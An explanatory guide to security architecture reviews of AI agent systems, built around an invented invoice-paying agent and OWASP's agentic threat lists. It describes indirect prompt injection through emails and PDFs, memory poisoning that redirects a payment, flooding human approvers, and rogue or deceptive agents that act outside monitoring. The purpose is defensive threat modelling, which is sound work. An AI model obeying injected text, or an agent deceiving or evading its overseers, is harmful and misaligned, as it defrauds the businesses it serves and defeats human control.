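# Security architecture reviews for AI agent systems: finding design flaws, mapping them to threat lists and fixing them

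## What is reviewed, and what a review produces

A security architecture review is a structured examination of a system's design for security flaws. Reviewers do it before the system goes into use and again after material changes. They work from drawings, documents and interviews rather than by attacking a running product, and they record each design flaw so that someone can decide what to do about it. The practice is older than language-model agents. *Architecture Assessment*, part of the SAMM maturity model from the software security foundation OWASP, describes the purpose as ensuring that an architecture meets its security and compliance requirements and sufficiently mitigates known threats.

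An agent system is software in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses steps and carries them out through tools, often with memory and delegated access. Unlike a conventional program, which follows paths its developers wrote, an agent follows a path that depends partly on the text it reads, and some of that text comes from strangers. The reviewer therefore has to find out what can reach the model and what the model can then do.

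### The parts of an agent system

The model reads text and produces text, including answers for people and requests to run tools. Developers give it standing instructions that set its task and limits. At each step, the software adds whatever else the model needs, such as the user's request, a document or the result of the last tool call. All of this sits together in the model's input, known as its context.

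OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats to agents and countermeasures, describes designs ranging from those where developers hard-code the order of the steps to those where the model chooses the order through its own reasoning. Designs in between use code to constrain the model. A reviewer needs to know where a system sits on that range because a fixed order of steps rules out actions that the model could take if it chose the order itself.

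Mixing texts in one context makes prompt injection possible. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although its author had no authority to give one. An attacker can type such text into a chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in an email, a web page or a tool's output for the agent to read. OWASP attributes the weakness to agents not separating data from instructions.

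Tools turn the model's output into actions, such as querying databases, running code, browsing the web or calling another company's service. An agent can reach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface in which the agent acts as the client and each tool sits behind a server. A review needs to check tools in combination as well as individually. OWASP points out that even when every tool enforces its own restrictions, an agent may chain several of them in a way nobody planned, for instance by fetching confidential data with one tool and putting it in a reply that an outsider can read.

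Memory may last for one session or persist across many. Retrieved documents are a separate source. The software searches a store, such as a company's contracts, and puts the matching passages into the context. The reviewer asks who can write to each source. The agent itself can often write to long-term memory, so an error it saves today can come back as background knowledge next month.

Every tool call also runs under some identity, often a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. OWASP warns that such accounts may lack the session-based oversight that comes with a human login. They can also have more rights than the person whose request the agent is handling. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, a guide to a ten-phase review of agent systems, includes the case of an agent whose service account lets it cross boundaries that its user should not be able to cross. A program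 that someone tricks into using its greater rights on their behalf is called a confused deputy.

Some systems contain several agents that pass tasks and results to each other, sometimes under a coordinating agent. Each link between them is another route for false information. The last part is the person who approves certain actions. The reviewer looks at which actions need approval, what the approver sees and how many requests arrive in a day. OWASP describes an attack that floods approvers with low-priority requests until they approve a fraudulent one.

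These parts are rarely separate machines or services. In most deployments, according to OWASP, planning, memory and tool use are part of the application. An existing diagram of a company's servers may therefore show an agent as a single box and omit most of what a reviewer needs.

### Trust boundaries and data flow diagrams

A trust boundary is a point in a design where data or requests pass between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* gives conventional examples, such as service interfaces, separate operating system processes, containers, and the line between the public internet and a private network. A call that crosses a boundary often needs authentication (checking who is calling) and authorisation (checking that the caller may do what it requests). The receiving side may have to treat incoming data as untrusted and check or block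 it.

Reviewers usually mark these boundaries on a data flow diagram. In its basic form, as Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, explain, the diagram has four types of element:

- external entities, such as users and outside services, which the system's owner does not directly control;
- processes, which receive data and change it or pass it on;
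- data stores, temporary or permanent;
- data flows, the movements between all of these.

Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* adds the trust boundary as a fifth element. The diagram for a real system soon becomes crowded. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed a small or medium-sized company's business intelligence system, which reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and writes market reports with the help of language models. Their diagram had 10 processes, 7 data stores, 27 data flows and 2 external entities.

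Agents fit this notation, except that no enforced boundary exists inside a model's context. Conventional boundaries rely on mechanisms such as a firewall, a login or the operating system's separation of processes, but a company's instruction and a sentence from a stranger's PDF enter the context as the same kind of input. If a diagram shows the model as one process with an arrow in from a mailbox and an arrow out to a payment system, the safe assumption is that anything from the mailbox can influence anything sent to the payment system. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* accordingly treats the interfaces between language models and deterministic components, such as databases, as high-risk points.

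### Four questions about an invoice agent

Most reviews include threat modelling, which the *Threat Modeling Manifesto* defines as analysing representations of a system to highlight security and privacy concerns. The manifesto, written by a working group of fifteen practitioners, organises this work around four questions. To see how they apply to an agent, suppose a company plans to let one handle its suppliers' invoices.

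Reviewers first answer the question "What are we working on?" by describing the system, in this case the invoice agent. A supplier emails a PDF invoice to the company's mailbox. The agent reads the email and the PDF, and their text enters the model's context alongside the company's instructions. The agent then searches the supplier records for the contract and adds the relevant passages to the same context. It also checks its long-term memory for notes on this supplier and may add new ones. If the invoice appears to match the contract, the agent calls a payment tool with a name, an amount and a bank account. The tool executes payments of up to 10,000 euros immediately. For larger payments, the agent writes a summary for a finance employee, who approves or refuses. Finally, the agent emails the supplier to confirm payment or ask for missing details. It makes all its calls to the company's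 systems under a single service account.

In a diagram, the supplier and the finance employee would be external entities, the agent and the payment tool would be processes, and the mailbox, supplier records and long-term memory would be data stores. The most obvious trust boundary lies between the supplier and the mailbox. Others lie at the payment tool and at the outgoing email, where information leaves the company. A diagram is not compulsory. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, notes that teams also use state machines and message sequence diagrams, and that a simple picture is enough to get different teams talking about the same thing. He prefers "working on" to "building" because "building" suggests that a team must analyse the entire system every time, including parts that nobody intends to change.

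The next question, "What can go wrong?", is deliberately plain. Shostack argues that it invites answers from people who have never learned the vocabulary of security and avoids debates about what counts as a threat. Teams that want more structure can turn to published threat lists or to STRIDE, a threat-modelling method from Microsoft whose name abbreviates six categories. For the invoice agent they might look like this:

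| STRIDE category | An example at the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | A fraudster writes under a supplier's name |
| Tampering | Someone alters a stored contract |
| Repudiation | Nobody can prove who ordered a payment |
| Information disclosure | One supplier learns another's prices |
| Denial of service | Thousands of PDFs block the queue |
| Elevation of privilege | A user with read access gains the power to pay |

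STRIDE ties its threat categories to the elements of the diagram, so an analyst checks each data store for information disclosure, for example. The categories predate language-model agents, and OWASP says practitioners must extend STRIDE or map it to AI vulnerabilities.

The design of the invoice agent contains four flaws:

- F1: Email text enters the same context that can call the payment tool. Anyone who knows the mailbox address can place words in front of the component that decides on payments, and the company may end up paying an invoice it does not owe.
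- F2: One service account can reach every supplier's records. While the agent handles an email from one supplier it can open the contracts of all the others, and it can also send email, so confidential terms could leave the company.
- F3: The agent writes facts from emails to long-term memory without a check. A false statement, say that a supplier has changed its bank, survives the email that contained it and can affect later invoices.
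- F4: The approver sees the agent's own summary and not the source payment data. If the agent has the wrong account number, or an attacker has misled it, the employee has nothing on the screen that would reveal the error.

The flaws can combine to let an attacker redirect a payment without needing a password. An attacker forges an email saying that a supplier has a new account, and the agent stores the account number (F3). Three weeks later, a genuine invoice for 40,000 euros arrives from the same supplier. The agent fills in the stored account number. The approver reads a summary with a familiar name, the correct amount and a reassuring note that the invoice matches the contract (F4), and approves the payment.

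The case is invented, but its components resemble examples that security practitioners already use. In one OWASP model, an indirect prompt injection causes an office assistant to replace a vendor's bank details with the attacker's, and the trusting user makes the transfer. In another, a manipulated invoice leads an agent that processes expense claims to email customer records to an outside address. Both models are also illustrative scenarios, so they show that these failures are plausible, but not how often they occur.

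The third question is "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. Eliminating a risk can mean dropping a function rather than adding a security feature. His example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents which the company never uses again. Accepting a risk can also be reasonable. With the invoice agent's threshold set at 10,000 euros, the company accepts the risk of a wrong payment below that sum, whether or not anyone consciously decided to. Part of the purpose of a review is to bring such choices to someone with the authority to make them. That person also has to accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the chosen controls are in place.

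Practitioners disagree about the wording of the fourth question. The Threat Modeling Manifesto has "Did we do a good enough job?", while Shostack, one of its fifteen authors, keeps "Did we do a good job?" in his own paper. He grants that the softer version helps organisations that are just starting, but objects that "good enough" is hard to assess and draws attention away from the long term. He began with mechanical checks of whether the team drew a diagram, found threats, filed tickets and fixed the problems. Later he added whether the participants would do it again and whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems over time. The mechanical checks are easy to apply on the day of the review but cannot show which threats the team overlooked. The later indicators can partly show this, but only after the system has been running for a while.

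### What goes into a review, what comes out and who takes part

A review starts with context. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* has teams first write down the system's business functions, the roles of its users and connected systems, the data it handles and the legal requirements that affect its security. The technical inputs are architecture and design documents, which OWASP SAMM advises supplementing with interviews of business owners and technical staff. Records of earlier design decisions also help because they show the trade-offs the designers made and the assumptions behind them. For an agent, the reviewer would add the standing instructions, a list of tools with the permissions behind each one, the rules for writing to memory and a sample of the approval screen, without which F4 would be hard to find.

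The reviewers use these materials to produce an inventory of components, a data flow diagram with trust boundaries and a list of the points where data or control crosses those boundaries. *MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process* calls for checking each crossing for authentication, authorisation, input validation, encryption, rate limits and logging, among other things, and for listing everything the system trusts without verifying. F3 would belong on that list.

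A review mainly produces findings. Each finding records a design flaw by identifying the component or data flow concerned, the missing or weak control, and the harm that can follow. Under OWASP SAMM, reviewers link every threat to the design feature that counters it and log unhandled threats as defects, which puts them in the same queue as ordinary bugs. The draft of NIST's *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), a secure software development framework from the US standards institute, also recommends that teams record why they approved each exception and re-evaluate it periodically. A complete handover therefore includes the flaws the company has accepted and the name of whoever accepted them.

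The sources differ on who should do the work. The Threat Modeling Manifesto answers "Everyone" and warns against depending on a single gifted expert. Shostack wants the people who build a component to analyse it, since they are best placed to deal with its threats. NIST calls for qualified people who had no part in the design, automated processes in the development toolchain, or both. OWASP SAMM puts technical staff with security knowledge in charge, with contributions from architects, developers, managers and business owners.

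Splitting the work into two stages resolves much of the disagreement. NIST's draft separates modelling risks during design from reviewing that design, and the reviewer's tasks include judging whether the team's risk model appears adequate. The builders can write the risk model and an outsider can check it. Agents give another reason to review the whole design at least once. If one team examines the mailbox and another the payment tool, each may find its own part sound and miss F1, which exists only because the two meet in the model's context. Shostack is wary of ever-larger scopes because a smaller share of the results can be acted on. That concern is fair for a large corporate network, but the invoice agent's design is small enough to fit on one sheet of paper.

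### Code scans, penetration tests and red teaming

NIST separates the design review from two later activities. In the first, people or tools examine human-readable code for vulnerabilities. A code scan, the automated form, can find an unsafe function or a breach of the organisation's coding rules, but the invoice agent could pass one without a warning. Its payment function might validate every field and log every call, and F1 would still be there, because the flaw is in which components the designers connected.

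The second activity is testing executable code, so it can't begin until some of the software runs. It includes penetration testing, in which testers simulate how an attacker might try to compromise the software. A successful attack is strong evidence of a flaw, stronger than a diagram, but it usually comes when changes have become expensive. Shostack compares threat modelling to measuring twice before cutting, and adds that teams that discover problems late have fewer choices and argue more about priority. A failed attack is weaker evidence of security for an agent than for conventional software, because a model may respond differently to the same text on another attempt.

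Red teaming has looser boundaries. It generally means an exercise in which a group plays the adversary and pursues a goal by any route that works, which for an agent includes manipulating the model as well as breaking into the software around it. OWASP's countermeasures include red teaming, for example simulated supply chain attacks that test whether an agent's defences hold. A red team might trick the invoice agent into making a false payment on the first morning and, having reached its goal, never look at the service account. The review would have listed F2 regardless, but it cannot measure how often the model would follow a forged instruction in an email. Testers can measure that once a working version exists, and NIST's draft suggests that they use the design records to plan their tests.

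## Reviewing a design from a threat list

To answer the question "What can go wrong?", a team can start from a blank sheet or from an existing list of threats. With a list, the reviewers check whether the design allows each threat and record a finding for each one it does. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative (ASI) has produced two such lists for agent systems. The guide *Agentic AI: Threats and Mitigations* lists 17 threats, numbered T1 to T17. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications numbers its entries ASI01 to ASI10.

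### The case for a shared list

With a shared threat list, teams can use the same names for the same problems. Suppose several teams review a company's twenty agents. One team describes F3, the invoice agent's unchecked memory, as "unvalidated notes". Another finds a similar flaw in a travel-booking agent and calls it "persistent injection". If both teams add the label T1, memory poisoning, anyone can find both flaws with one search.

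In the post that announced the shorter list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe it as a shared language that connects to OWASP's other lists. They also report that Microsoft's work on agent failure modes cites the longer list, and that products from Microsoft and Amazon Web Services refer to it or embed it. This is OWASP's own account of its influence, but other groups also use the lists to state what their work covers. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which describes guardrails (software that checks an agent's inputs and actions), includes a table that compares its risks with both lists and names the entries it covers, which are 8 of the 17 T entries and 6 of the 10 ASI entries. A buyer can tell from this table, for example, that the guardrails don't cover supply chain attacks.

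Coverage figures can overstate how thorough the tests are. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) checks a set of test attacks against 25 OWASP categories and finds 11 represented and 3 partly covered. It counts a category as represented if at least one attack falls under it, and warns that this does not mean the tests cover every variant.

People outside security teams also use this vocabulary. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) sorts 55 AI threats by how insurance policies treat them. It lists closely related threats separately, partly because insurers and underwriters refer to the OWASP catalogue and those of MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. A company that labels its findings using these catalogues can therefore discuss them with an insurer without first agreeing on terminology.

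A threat list also helps newcomers, who are unlikely to think of a threat such as memory poisoning if they have never heard of it. A developer who has never drawn a data flow diagram can read the entry on memory poisoning and ask whether a stranger can write to the agent's memory. OWASP chose not to build its longer list around a particular threat-modelling method because methods can discourage people who are still learning about a new technology.

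Reviewers can also learn from a list what has gone wrong in other systems. Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a known incident or exploit for six of the ten ASI entries. For ASI01, for example, they cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak data. They name none for ASI03, ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09, so their claim that the risks are "not theoretical" is better supported for some entries than for others.

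*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of AI agent failures, gives broader evidence. All 451 of its records within the Top 10's scope have at least one ASI code, but this result is weaker than it sounds because a record can have several codes and the categories are wide. The registry presents its counts as a description of its own catalogue, not an estimate of how common each problem is. It also has written rules for the evidence each code requires, which suggests that people can apply the categories to real cases. ASI07, for instance, requires that someone injected, spoofed, replayed, intercepted or altered a message between agents.

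### The two OWASP lists and how they relate

The longer list came first. OWASP began publishing its guidance on agents in February 2025, and *Agentic AI* opened the series. Version 1.0 ended at T15. Version 1.1, from December 2025, added T16 and T17:

| Entry | What can happen |
|---|---|
| T1 Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious data in the agent's memory |
| T2 Tool misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into abusing a tool it has permission to use |
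| T3 Privilege compromise | An attacker exploits excessive or badly managed permissions |
| T4 Resource overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or outside services |
| T5 Cascading hallucination attacks | Plausible but false information spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
| T6 Intent breaking and goal manipulation | An attacker redirects the agent's goals or plans |
| T7 Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | The agent pursues a goal by harmful or deceptive means |
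| T8 Repudiation and untraceability | Nobody can trace what the agent did or why |
| T9 Identity spoofing and impersonation | An attacker poses as a user or an agent, or steals an agent's identity |
| T10 Overwhelming human in the loop | The people who oversee the agent face more than they can properly check |
| T11 Unexpected RCE and code attacks | An attacker gets the agent to produce or run malicious code (RCE is remote code execution) |
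| T12 Agent communication poisoning | An attacker feeds false information into messages between agents |
| T13 Rogue agents in multi-agent systems | A malicious or compromised agent acts outside normal monitoring |
| T14 Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust each other |
| T15 Human manipulation | An attacker uses the agent to mislead someone who trusts it |
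| T16 Insecure inter-agent protocol abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in standards such as MCP or A2A, a standard for messages between agents |
| T17 Supply chain compromise | A model, library, tool or other component brings harmful content into the agent |

OWASP limits this list to threats that agents create or change. For other threats, it refers readers to its lists for web applications, programming interfaces and language-model applications, and to outside catalogues. If the invoice agent's search of supplier records has an ordinary database injection flaw, which lets an attacker insert commands into a query, no T entry clearly fits it.

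OWASP released the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Its press release describes more than a year of research and review, with input from over 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). In the slide deck *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) calls the Top 10 a compass for the main risks, built on the group's existing work. OWASP updated the longer list to version 1.1 at the same time so the two lists would fit together.

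The definitions below condense those in Sotiropoulos's slides and in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. The matches in the right-hand column come from comparing the two lists' wording and are not OWASP's official crosswalk.

| Entry | What it covers | Nearest T entries |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious content changes the agent's objectives or decisions | T6 |
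| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, because of manipulated input, an ambiguous request or excessive rights | T2 |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent inherits, reuses or leaks credentials that give more access than the task needs | T3, T9 |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Tools, prompts, models or outside agents that the system loads contain harmful logic | T17 |
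| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Crafted input leads the agent to generate or run unsafe code | T11 |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False content in memory, retrieved documents or the context distorts later decisions | T1 |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Agents exchange messages without adequate encryption, authentication or checks on content | T12, T16 |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One fault or malicious event spreads through connected agents and grows | T5 |
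| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | People trust the agent's output too much and approve something harmful | T10, T15 |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts on its own | T7, T13 |

Some of these matches are loose. T5 is about false information, whereas ASI08 covers any fault that spreads, including a correct message that sets off an excessive reaction. T10 includes overload, which can cause an approver to make mistakes even if they do not trust the agent.

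Three T entries have no close partner. T14 overlaps with ASI03 and ASI07, depending on whether the attacker abuses delegated rights or messages. T4 has no ASI equivalent, although the Top 10 for language-model applications has an entry on unbounded consumption. T8, which covers untraceability, does not fit well anywhere in the ASI Top 10. A reviewer who used only that list could miss that the invoice agent makes every call under one service account, so a log might show the account but not the email that prompted a payment. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring system for agent vulnerabilities, does include untraceability. It uses its own category names, which an appendix maps to the ASI Top 10.

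### Six questions for the invoice agent

OWASP organises the longer list around six questions about a system, which it calls a decision path. When the answer to a question is yes, the reviewer checks the corresponding group of threats, which can probably wait if the answer is no.

| Question | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent decide for itself which steps to take? | T6, T7, T8 |
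| 2. Does it rely on stored memory for its decisions? | T1, T5 |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside services? | T2, T3, T4, T11, T16, T17 |
| 4. Does the system rely on authentication to verify users, tools or services? | T9 |
| 5. Does it need people to reach its goals or work properly? | T10, T15 |
| 6. Does it rely on several agents that interact? | T12, T13, T14 |

**Autonomous planning.** The answer is yes, because the invoice agent's model judges whether an invoice matches the contract and decides whether to call the payment tool. T6 leads directly to F1, the flaw that lets email text enter the context that can trigger a payment. In one of OWASP's scenarios for T6, an attacker adds small sub-goals over time, so that the agent drifts from its task while its reasoning still looks sensible. A reviewer of the invoice agent would ask whether a series of harmless-looking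 emails could gradually change how the agent treats a supplier.

T7 is harder to apply because OWASP defines it in two ways. Its summary table describes behaviour that arises without direct malicious input, but the decision path also includes attackers who exploit prompt injection. Under the wider definition, T7 could also apply to F1. For T8, the reviewer would have to ask the developers what the system records for each payment, because the description of the invoice agent does not mention logs.

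**Memory.** The agent reads its notes on each supplier and can add to them, so F3 is a case of T1. In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to an AI travel agent until the agent stores in memory that chartered flights are free. A forged message about a supplier's new bank account works in much the same way, but might only need to be sent once.

F3 also allows T5. Suppose the agent misreads one digit of an account number in a blurry PDF and saves the result. When the next invoice arrives, the agent may treat the stored number as confirmed. OWASP calls the category an attack, but its explanation includes errors that the agent produces itself and reinforces through memory. The reviewer should therefore ask about the agent's own mistakes as well as forged emails.

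**Tools.** This question leads to the largest group of threats. T2 applies to F1 because the payment tool would act within its permissions but pay the wrong person or amount. OWASP gives the example of a booking system that an attacker manipulates into reserving 500 seats instead of one. The equivalent check for the payment tool is whether anything outside the model limits the name, amount and account number the agent passes to it.

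F2, the service account that can open every supplier's records, belongs under T3. In a similar OWASP scenario, an attacker uses an agent's access to several company systems to get from personnel data to financial data, which is possible because nothing confines the agent to its current task. With the invoice agent, the attacker would move from one supplier's contract to another's.

The other four entries need less time:

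- T4 leads to the question of how many PDFs a sender can submit, and how large they can be.
- T11 looks irrelevant because the agent has no tool for running code, though the reviewer should confirm that its PDF software cannot run any either.
- T16 matters if the agent reaches its tools through MCP, which the design documents should show.
- T17 covers the model, the PDF reader and any framework the developers built on.

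**Authentication.** This question can be misread. The agent logs in to the company's own systems, so the answer is yes for those systems, and under T9 the reviewer checks how the company stores and replaces the service account's credentials. OWASP describes an attacker who finds a long-lived agent token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it without interacting with the agent.

On the suppliers' side, the agent accepts an email without checking who sent it. Someone who takes the question literally could answer that the system does not rely on authentication there and move on, even though the missing authentication is the problem. It would be safer to ask where the system should verify someone's identity and whether it does.

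**Human involvement.** A finance employee approves payments above 10,000 euros. F4, the approval screen that shows only the agent's summary, fits T15 because the employee has to trust text that an attacker may have influenced. It could also fit T10, which is mainly about too many requests but includes a scenario in which an attacker hides critical information from the person who decides. The reviewer can record both labels, provided they also state in the finding what is missing from the screen.

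**Multiple agents.** The company has only one agent, so T12, T13 and T14 do not apply. They would apply if it later added a second agent, for example to check contracts.

The labels for the four flaws then look like this:

| Finding | *Agentic AI* v1.1 | Agentic Top 10 for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| F1: email text can influence payments | T6, T2 | ASI01, ASI02 |
| F2: one account opens all supplier records | T3 | ASI03 |
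| F3: unchecked facts enter long-term memory | T1, T5 | ASI06 |
| F4: the approver sees only the agent's summary | T15, possibly T10 | ASI09 |

All four flaws map to entries in both lists, but they were known in advance, so this does not prove that a reviewer starting with the lists would have found them. Finding F2, in particular, requires looking up what the service account can access. A reviewer following T3 would examine permissions, but would still need an inventory of accounts and data stores to know where to look.

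The path also saves less work than it appears to, and is more useful for ordering a discussion than for filtering threats. Five of the six answers for this small agent are yes, which leaves 14 of the 17 threats to consider. Most useful agents have tools, and many have memory and an approval step, so a similar number will probably apply to them.

Working entry by entry can also separate flaws that are most dangerous together. The redirected payment at the invoice agent depends on both F3 and F4. Sotiropoulos describes almost the same sequence as an example of ASI09, in which a poisoned memory entry leads an assistant to say it has verified a supplier payment, and a finance operator approves the fraud. A reviewer who reads that example may well connect the two flaws, but the six questions do not include a step for combining findings, so the team has to add one.

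### What happens to labels when the edition changes

OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications is older than its lists for agents and covers risks such as prompt injection in any software built on a language model. Reviewers often need it alongside the agent lists, and *Agentic AI* refers to it throughout. OWASP lists a 2026 edition with the date 3 August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* and Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* give its ten categories in the same order, which Real Python identifies as the rank order. Since the numbers follow the ranks, most of them now mean something else:

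| Number | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| LLM02 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| LLM03 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| LLM04 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| LLM05 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| LLM06 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| LLM07 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
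| LLM08 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| LLM09 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
| LLM10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

Only the first two categories keep their numbers. Nine of the ten category names are unchanged, and hidden context exposure appears to replace system prompt leakage, which is the exposure of an application's standing instructions.

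Suppose a reviewer examined the invoice agent in spring 2026 and labelled F1 "LLM06", which then meant excessive agency (the model has more power to act than it should). In October a developer picks up the ticket and looks up LLM06 in the current edition, where it now means unbounded consumption, the uncontrolled use of computing resources. The developer limits the number of requests per hour and closes the ticket, but an attacker can still obtain a false payment with one email.

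Writing "LLM06:2025" would have prevented the mistake. OWASP's *Agentic AI* includes the year when it relates T2 and T3 to LLM06:2025, T4 to LLM10:2025 and T17 to LLM03:2025. If a spreadsheet shortens these references to "LLM06" or "LLM03", readers of the new edition will look up the wrong entries.

The longer agent list has avoided this problem so far because it isn't a ranking, so OWASP added T16 and T17 at the end without renumbering the earlier entries. A ranked list has to renumber its categories whenever their order changes. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications is numbered the same way, so a later edition may move its entries too. Its year also needs attention, since the edition "for 2026" came out in December 2025.

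A threat's description and name can be inconsistent even when its number is stable. Version 1.1 of *Agentic AI* adds T17 for supply chain compromise, but one passage still says that the guide adds no new supply chain threat because LLM03:2025 already covers it. The passage looks like a remnant of version 1.0. In Sotiropoulos's January 2026 presentation, an overview slide uses "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01 and "Memory & Context Injection" for ASI06, while the detailed slides use the published names.

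Other papers use their own numbering. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* numbers the ten ASI entries T-11 to T-20, so its T-11 is agent goal hijack, while OWASP's T11, without the hyphen, is unexpected code execution. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* shortens OWASP's T1 to T15 to A1 to A15 to save space in a table. These labels make sense within their own documents, but a label cited elsewhere should include the name of the list, the edition and preferably the category name.

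### Where MITRE ATLAS and CWE fit

The OWASP entries describe kinds of risk to an application. MITRE maintains two catalogues that classify related things, and a reviewer may want to add labels from them to some findings.

ATLAS classifies attacks on AI systems. It groups techniques, such as prompt injection, under tactics, which are the attacker's goals at each stage, such as gaining access or getting data out. A reviewer would add ATLAS labels when writing out an attack as a sequence of steps, or when passing findings to a red team or to the staff who watch for attacks in a running system. For the forged bank details, the sequence would run from the email to the memory entry to the payment. OWASP cites ATLAS as one reference for threats outside its own list.

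CWE, the Common Weakness Enumeration, classifies the mistakes in software and hardware that make attacks possible. It is most useful once a finding is specific enough for a developer to act on. F2 resembles CWE-250 (execution with unnecessary privileges), and F4 resembles CWE-451 (user interfaces that misrepresent critical information). Both weaknesses also occur in software without AI, and the developers fixing them may know the CWE labels better than the ASI codes.

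Some design flaws have no good match in CWE, and forcing a match has little benefit. A small team with four findings can reasonably give each one a single OWASP label and leave the other catalogues until someone needs them.

### Are the lists too narrow and too coarse?

The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits OWASP's two AI top-ten lists, one for language-model applications and one for agents, with turning scattered research into accessible, testable categories. It criticizes them for covering only the ten most prominent risks and for giving little coverage to the stages of a system's life and to content safety (harmful or inappropriate output). It also finds that they lack detail on how attacks appear in practice and are hard to turn into controls.

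Cisco has its own framework to promote, so it has an interest in finding gaps in OWASP's guidance. However, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name Cisco's Hyrum Anderson among the experts who reviewed that guidance.

On its page for the Top 10, OWASP (2025) calls the list "a clear starting point" that condenses a larger body of guidance. That body includes the T entries, with their scenarios and countermeasures, and separate guides to threat modelling, secure development and governance. On this view, ten entries are enough for an introduction, and readers who need more can find it in the other documents.

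The reply deals with much of the complaint about scope. T4 and T8 are missing from the agentic Top 10 but appear in the longer list, and OWASP publishes separate guidance for several stages of development. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reviews the whole suite and finds it strongest on memory poisoning, document retrieval, the tool supply chain, communication between agents and the protection of approval steps. The suite's remaining gaps include attacks on graphics processors, agents that keep learning by reinforcement while in use, and some specialised planning methods. None of these matters much for the invoice agent, which suggests that the suite is broad enough for ordinary office systems. A company whose agents keep training on live data would need other sources.

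The reply also depends on people reading beyond the first document. A manager who asks for "OWASP Top 10 compliance" will probably get a table with ten rows. In the SingGuard-NSFA figures, the same guardrails cover 60 per cent of the Top 10 but only 47 per cent of the T entries, so the choice of list can affect how complete the coverage looks.

Cisco's point about detail also holds for the labels. ASI01 would apply to the invoice agent whether the hidden instruction arrived in the body of an email, in white text in a PDF or in an altered contract. These routes may need different defences, and a developer cannot tell from the label alone which one the reviewer found. *Agentic AI* is more specific, with 66 short attack scenarios across its 17 entries. But most are only a sentence or two long and describe imagined systems at other companies, so the finding itself has to include the detail a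 developer needs.

Whether the lists lead to controls depends on the entry. For T1, OWASP recommends checking content before it enters memory, which is close to what F3 requires. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* finds similarly concrete measures under ASI06, such as recording where each memory came from and being able to roll back a bad change. For T15, the summary table recommends monitoring the agent, restricting its tools, limiting its ability to display links and filtering manipulated responses. Those measures may reduce the chance of a false summary, but none would show the finance employee the source payment data. OWASP expands on its recommendations in mitigation playbooks, but the reviewer still has to adapt that general advice to a particular design.

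Other organisations have begun some of that work. LatticeFlow has converted the ten ASI risks into 41 controls, four of them for ASI01, and links controls to evaluations that a system can pass or fail. This shows that the Top 10 can support testable requirements, but it also supports part of Cisco's complaint, because someone had to write those requirements before anyone could test against them.

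OWASP recommends that practitioners choose a method for analysing designs that suits their organisation, and does not claim that its lists replace one. It also points to what MAESTRO, which examines an agent system layer by layer, adds for agents. A team that has never reviewed an agent can still sensibly start with the six questions and an afternoon spent on the T entries, especially if it draws the data flows first and asks each question about a specific part of the drawing.

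## Reviewing a design from its layers, assets and attack paths

Reviewers can also begin with the system itself, working out what parts the agent consists of, what the company could lose through it and how an attacker could cause that loss. They then check the published threat lists for attacks they have not thought of. MAESTRO, a method from an industry association called the Cloud Security Alliance, examines an agent system layer by layer. MATRA, by researchers at KU Leuven and other institutions, starts from the worst outcomes and works backwards.

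### Why start from the system?

The label T1, memory poisoning, applies to both a restaurant recommendation agent and the invoice agent, but the possible harm depends on the tools each can use. A false entry in the restaurant agent's memory may lead someone to a bad restaurant, while one in the invoice agent's memory can send 40,000 euros to a criminal. Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) argue in *MATRA* that OWASP's lists and similar catalogues mainly describe which kinds of problem exist. A company still has to place each threat in its own workflow, trace how an attack would travel through its tools and memory, and decide which fix matters most to the business.

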